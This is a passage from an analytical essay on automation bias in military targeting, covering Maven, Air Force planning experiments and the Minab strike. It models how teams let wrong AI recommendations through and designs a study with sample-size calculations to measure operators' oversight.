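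Groups were as biased as individuals, and neither a hierarchical nor a horizontal structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Results from studies of individuals may therefore carry over to groups, but meeting as a group is unlikely to remove the errors.

These experiments apply to automation bias only by analogy, because none of these biases concerns machines. But in Skitka's cockpit simulator, two-person crews also missed about as many failures as people working alone.

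A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a strike needs the approval of an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each of whom would accept a wrong recommendation 18% of the time, as young civilians did in the aircraft task. If they judge independently, a wrong recommendation gets past all three about 0.6% of the time. But sometimes one thing misleads everybody, such as a high confidence score that all three have seen. Let *c* be the share of cases in which they accept or reject together. The share of wrong recommendations that get through is then

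*c* × 0.18 + (1 − *c*) × 0.18³.

If *c* is a tenth, this is about 2.3%, four times the rate for independent judges. If *c* is a half, it is about 9%. A headquarters might therefore gain more by lowering *c* than by training each person to be slightly more sceptical. For example, the lawyer could look at the image before seeing the software's score or hearing the analyst's view. None of these games or group experiments measured *c* for machine advice.

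### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

Exercises use real staffs, real software and the procedures that units would follow in war. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used them to develop its use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Emelia Probasco reported for CSET in 2024 that about 20 people with Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

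The comparison measures output, not how many wrong targets the 20 people stopped. It is also loose, because an exercise is easier than a war, and computers and communications had improved in many other ways since 2003. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each is responsible for a hundred times as many, and either the software does most of the checking that the 2,000 did or nobody does it.

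Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer in the corps could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. His time per target therefore fell from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. That could be harmless if Maven saved him the work of finding and opening files, but it would be dangerous if he had stopped examining what was in them. We can't tell from the approval rate alone which of these happened.

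Manson also reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. The software may well have improved since. If these figures described a simple choice between tank and no tank, the earlier formula for final accuracy would apply. A soldier who deferred to Maven in a fifth of disagreements would be right 79% of the time, and one who deferred in four fifths would be right 65% of the time. The second, more hurried soldier would look more productive. To find out which kind of soldier it has, the corps would need to record what soldiers decide when Maven is wrong, as well as how accurate soldiers and Maven are separately.

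### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments in battle management called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle management includes deciding which aircraft or weapon should deal with which threat. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that in one experiment software had produced ten plans within seconds, while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked.

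The Air Force reported better results from a later round, in which 97% of the best software's plans were workable. People working without it took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. These figures are more useful than the corps's figures because they measure quality as well as speed. They may slightly overstate the software's advantage, because the Air Force chose the best of several products after seeing the results, and that product's lead may have been partly luck.

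These results are still little evidence about oversight, which depends on how a battle manager handles the 3% of the software's plans that are bad. If the failures are independent, a list of ten plans will contain at least one bad plan about 26% of the time. By the earlier inequality, a battle manager would improve on the software only if they were more than 32 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than devising a good one, so the 48% does not show that people would fail at this, but it is a reason to test them. An experimenter could slip a few unworkable plans into the list and count how many the battle managers chose, as Skitka did with the failures in her simulator.

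### Maven in the war with Iran

In combat, the errors are real but much harder to count. Keating cites US officials who say US forces used both Maven and Claude widely in the 2026 bombing campaign in Iran. During that campaign, a strike mistakenly hit a school in Minab, killing at least 175 people, mainly children. When Keating wrote in June 2026, it was unclear whether either system had played a part.

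Wide use shows that commanders found the software useful or had orders to use it, but it is not evidence that operators caught its errors. The Minab strike is not yet evidence that operators missed an error. Even if investigators established that the software had proposed the school as a target, a single accident could not show how often operators had rejected other bad proposals.

The amount of use also matters because every new use brings in operators who have not seen how the software fails at that task. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation has replaced weapons that act alone as the most urgent problem. It notes that the US Secretary of War wants forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". Operators in a war seldom learn soon afterwards whether the software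 identified a target correctly, and some never learn. An analyst choosing targets in Iran had no equivalent of the reliable gauges in Skitka's simulator.

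## Where the views part, and the study that would decide between them

Nobody can count the bad recommendations that operators turn down in a war, so people who disagree about military oversight of AI argue from experiments, games and accident reports. Some of them are answering different questions, but they do disagree on three points. The first is whether professionals differ from the public only in how often they make errors, or also in how they respond when conditions change. The second is whether the differences come from the people or from their tasks. The third is whether the choices people make alone predict what a team will do.

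### Level or response

Professionals can respond as the public does and still be better overseers because of their military education. Kertzer's evidence for the first view compares treatment effects, while Kahn and colleagues' evidence for the second compares error rates. The two views conflict only if a change that helps civilians helps officers by a different amount. The West Point experiment allows one such comparison. When the adviser sounded well tested, cadets changed their answers 3.9 points more often, and young civilians only 0.3 points more often. The groups therefore differed in their responses as well as their error rates, although the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft could explain both differences.

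A sharper example comes from politics. Guntermann and Lenz point to an experiment by Steven Rosenzweig in which the public expected voters to punish candidates who support political violence, while elites, if anything, expected the violence to help the candidates. Elites have a professional interest in how voters react, much as officers have one in how often a targeting system fails. If professionals respond differently from the public mainly on subjects they know from work, surveys of the public will be least reliable for predicting the effects of changes such as showing operators a system's error record.

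### People or tasks

Most of the main studies cannot separate the person from the task, because both change from one study to the next:

| Study | People | Task | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Public in nine countries | Identify aircraft, then see advice | Changed answers | Reliance rises, then falls, with AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets and young civilians | The same aircraft task | Wrong advice followed | Cadets follow less of it |
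| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Judge strikes on a copy of a targeting system | Strikes approved | Fewer on a machine's word than on an analyst's |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire in video clips | Correct decisions | AI labels make no detectable difference |
| Logg and colleagues | US security professionals and the public | Estimates and forecasts | Weight on advice | Professionals move less towards any advice |
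| Skitka | Students | Watch gauges in a simulated cockpit | Missed events and wrong instructions followed | The aid adds errors of both kinds |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Fly a simulator with a false fire warning | Engine shut down | Nearly all obey the warning |
| Lushenko | War college officers | Rate descriptions of AI systems | Stated trust | Falls with autonomy and civilian deaths |
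| Lamparth and colleagues | Teams of security experts | Play a crisis near Taiwan | Orders for an AI weapon | Accuracy makes no detectable difference |

Only two of the nine studies, by Kahn and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, gave professionals and lay people the same task. None had the same people do both a simple task and a realistic one. The Israeli personnel were wary of the machine and Skitka's students followed it, but the two groups also differed in their training, the stakes and what they could check. These results don't show how the students would have judged strikes or how the Israelis would have watched gauges.

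The professionals who resisted machine advice mostly met an unfamiliar system in a short session, while the pilots who obeyed the false warning flew highly automated aircraft for a living. Pilots may be more trusting than soldiers, or anyone who works with a good machine for long enough may stop doubting it. The second explanation is more worrying for armed forces, because their operators will eventually have long experience with good machines too.

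The Israeli study does not clearly favour either side. Its abstract, which Schneier reprints, attributes variation in trust to personal predispositions, perceived stakes and the information the interface provides. Only the first is a trait of the person. Shereshevsky concludes that researchers should study when reliance on AI rises or falls, which is a better question than whether soldiers are biased towards or against machines.

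*The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025) reports that legislators largely resemble the public in what they know about policy, how they learn and how they reason. Yet they seem to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they vote, which the study attributes to legislative institutions and processes. Good enough briefings and reviews could likewise help officers in a headquarters rely on accurate beliefs. But a targeting officer may have 45 seconds to decide, far less time than a legislature can spend on a bill.

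An institution can also set the number of errors in advance. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to judge a target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders had largely decided, before any operator looked at a target, how many wrong ones would get through, and a comparison of careful and careless operators would miss the main cause of the errors.

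### Carrying a result to another population

If people's traits explain the differences, a researcher who knows what kinds of people serve in a force should be able to predict how it will behave. The usual method is reweighting, which takes the effect within each subgroup and weights it by that subgroup's share of the target population:

*E\** = Σ *w\**(*g*) × *E*(*g*).

*g* is a subgroup, *E*(*g*) is the effect the study measured in that subgroup, *w\**(*g*) is that subgroup's share of the target population, and Σ means the sum over all subgroups. The same sum works for a rate, such as how often people change their answers after AI advice.

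The nine-country curve supplies the rates for an example, with 20% switching at the lowest AI background, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top. Treat these as the rates for people with low, middle and high backgrounds, and invent the shares:

| AI background | Switching rate | Share of the public | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Middle | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| High | 16% | 10% | 30% |
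| Weighted average | | 22.6% | 21.3% |

The force has three times as many people with a high background as the public, but it switches only 1.3 percentage points less often, or about 6%. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the young civilians did. Reweighting can't produce a difference that large, because the switching rates are 16%, 20% and 25%. Even a force made up entirely of people at the top of the scale, who switch 16% of the time, would switch only 36% less often than a public made up entirely of people at the peak, who switch 25% of the time.

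Not every switch of answer is a mistake, however, and people with more AI background may choose better which advice to follow. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that the share of switches that were mistakes fell from about half at the lowest background to about 30% at the highest. If those shares hold for everybody and the middle group's is 40%, mistaken switches make up 10% of rounds for the low and middle groups and 4.8% for the high group. The weighted average is then 9.5% for the public and 8.4% for the force, or about 11% lower.

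On these figures, AI background could halve the error rate only if nearly everyone in the force scored at the top of the scale. The cadets averaged 0.41 out of 1, so AI background alone cannot explain their advantage. This is consistent with Kahn and colleagues' regression, in which background had no detectable relation to following wrong advice.

### What the two error rates would mean on duty

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong, operators who accept wrong advice 18.2% of the time, as the young civilians did, would let through about nine of the 50 errors. At the cadets' rate of 8.3%, they would let through about four. The margins of error around the two rates give ranges of roughly 8 to 11 errors for civilians and 2 to 6 for cadets.

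Five fewer errors per 1,000 recommendations could mean five fewer strikes on the wrong building. But refusing just half a percentage point more of the system's 950 correct recommendations would add about five missed strikes. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, the better overseers could refuse about five percentage points more of the correct recommendations before losing their advantage. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, so an armed force may count wrong strikes carefully without ever counting the correct recommendations its operators refused.

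Neither figure applies if operators see the advice before they answer, because both rates count only people who changed an earlier answer to match the machine's. Researchers would instead have to count how often the final decision agrees with a wrong recommendation, including when the operator would have made the same mistake unaided. If people's first answers are as accurate as their practice answers, these cases add about 24 errors to the civilians' nine and about 12 to the cadets' four.

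The totals of 33 and 16 could be too high or too low. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people agreed with the AI's errors less often overall when they saw its verdict from the start (2.12% of decisions, against 2.82% when they answered first), so early advice may prevent some independent mistakes while causing others. Nobody knows whether it would prevent more mistakes than it causes among trained operators, who make fewer independent mistakes. Operators might also let through a larger share of errors than either group did if their system were right 95% of the time instead of half the time.

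### From one person to a team

A low individual error rate protects a headquarters only if its members do not make the same errors. In the earlier formula for a strike that needs three approvals, *c* was the share of cases in which everyone accepts or rejects together. Three people with the civilians' error rate and a *c* of 0.1 would approve a little over 2% of wrong recommendations. Three people with the cadets' lower error rate and a *c* of 0.5 would approve about 4%, so they would do worse as a team despite being better overseers individually.

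*c* may be high even among confident people. In the nine-country survey, respondents with higher practice scores switched to the AI's answer less often, but people switched to a well-tested human analyst's answer about 24% of the time whatever their score. Headquarters staff are in a similar position when an experienced colleague makes a recommendation. If the colleague took it from the software, confidence that would make staff less likely to defer to the software directly may do little to stop them from deferring to the colleague.

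Kahn and colleagues also raise the possibility that a procedure tells staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed it would let errors through without being biased, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the procedure. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

### Two kinds of people, two kinds of task

A study that could decide between the views would have lay people and serving operators each do a simple task and a realistic one. Horowitz and Kahn suggested comparing several military tasks, and Kahn and colleagues called for samples of non-commissioned officers and of officers in mid-career or later. A single study would need to vary both the people and the task, because varying only one would leave the same ambiguity.

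The simple task could be the aircraft survey. The realistic one would combine the strengths of two existing experiments. The Israeli researchers copied a real targeting system, but their participants' approvals had no known right answer. Dobos and colleagues had a right answer for every clip, based on the rules of engagement and the law of war, but showed participants one short scene at a time. In the combined task, participants would work through a queue of targets on a copy of the real interface, and the researchers would know which targets were real. The recommendation would be visible from the start, with the source images a click away. Participants would also have a second duty and a superior waiting for results.

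Several details matter for a fair comparison:

- The software should be wrong equally often in both tasks, say 5% of the time. Otherwise its accuracy would change along with the task.
- Lay people should practise each task until they are as accurate as the operators without the software, so that any remaining gap cannot come from skill at recognising targets.
- Participants should be able to override a recommendation actively, as Kahn and colleagues propose, so that researchers can tell a deliberate rejection from mere loyalty to a first answer.
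- The queue should leave out some real targets, so that the study can detect errors of omission.
- Half of each group, chosen at random, should hear an explanation of the errors people make with automation, like the one that helped Skitka's students. This would show whether the groups differ in response as well as in level.

The researchers should also check that participants noticed and understood the explanation. Guntermann and Lenz found such a check for only 13 of the treatments they studied. Without one, if the explanation had no effect, nobody could tell whether participants were unpersuaded or had not noticed or understood it.

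Each view would then face a result that could count against it:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals respond as the public does | The explanation reduces errors by about the same amount in both groups | It helps one group much more than the other |
| Military education makes better overseers | Operators accept less wrong advice in both tasks and refuse no more right advice | The gap disappears once lay people match the operators' skill |
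| Professionals reject advice too readily | Operators refuse so much right advice that they do worse than lay people | Their extra refusals fall mostly on wrong advice |
| The job matters more than the person | Both groups accept far more wrong advice in the realistic task, and the gap between them shrinks | Operators keep their full lead in the realistic task |

The study could add people whom the military has accepted for the job but not yet trained, to help separate the effects of selection from those of training. An armed force could also assign recruits to different training courses at random, which a university could not easily arrange.

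People may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A reader commenting on Schneier's post raised this about the Israeli experiments, whose results seemed so unlike the reports from Gaza. Researchers could hide the planted errors inside routine training, after telling operators that errors would appear at some point in the year. The warning might still make operators more careful than usual, but less so than a laboratory session would.

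### How many errors the study would need

Only wrong recommendations reveal whether people accept wrong advice, so the sample size depends on how many of those participants see. To tell an error rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 holds the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, *n* is about 180. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, each group must judge about 3,600 recommendations to see 180 wrong ones. At the pace of the officer who approved 80 targets an hour with Maven, that is 45 hours of work per group. Making the software wrong 20% of the time would cut the number to 900 per group, but participants would then oversee a much worse system than any they are likely to use.

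The formula treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same person are not. Someone who accepts one wrong recommendation without looking will probably accept the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no likeness to 1 for identical. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1 and each person judges 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong. The multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 340 wrong recommendations, which means 35 people and 7,000 recommendations. If each person judged 1,000 recommendations, to give complacency time to develop, 22 people would be enough, but between them they would have to judge 22,000.

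That is enough to compare two groups on one task. The central question is whether the operators' lead on the simple task persists on the realistic one, and answering it requires comparing the difference between the groups on one task with the difference on the other. Suppose the lead is ten percentage points on the simple task and disappears on the realistic one because operators accept 18.2% of wrong advice, as lay people do. Detecting that change would take about 420 wrong recommendations for each group on each task. With 200 recommendations per person per task and the same *ρ*, the study would need about 80 lay people and 80 operators, each doing both tasks. If the lead only halved, it would need about 300 of each.

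Comparing how much the explanation helps each group would also mean comparing differences, so it would need samples of similar size or larger. These are large samples for serving operators, but the Israeli researchers recruited 2,015 military personnel, and an armed force running the study itself could include it in training.

Testing teams would take more work. If each member of a three-person team accepts 8.3% of wrong advice, researchers would need about 350 wrong recommendations for each kind of team to distinguish a *c* of 0.1 from a *c* of 0.5. At a 5% error rate, that means 7,000 recommendations for each kind of team, and all three members would have to judge every one. Researchers could learn more from fewer cases by having members record a private verdict before they talk. But people who must record a verdict first may judge more independently than they would on duty, so some teams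 should work without that step.
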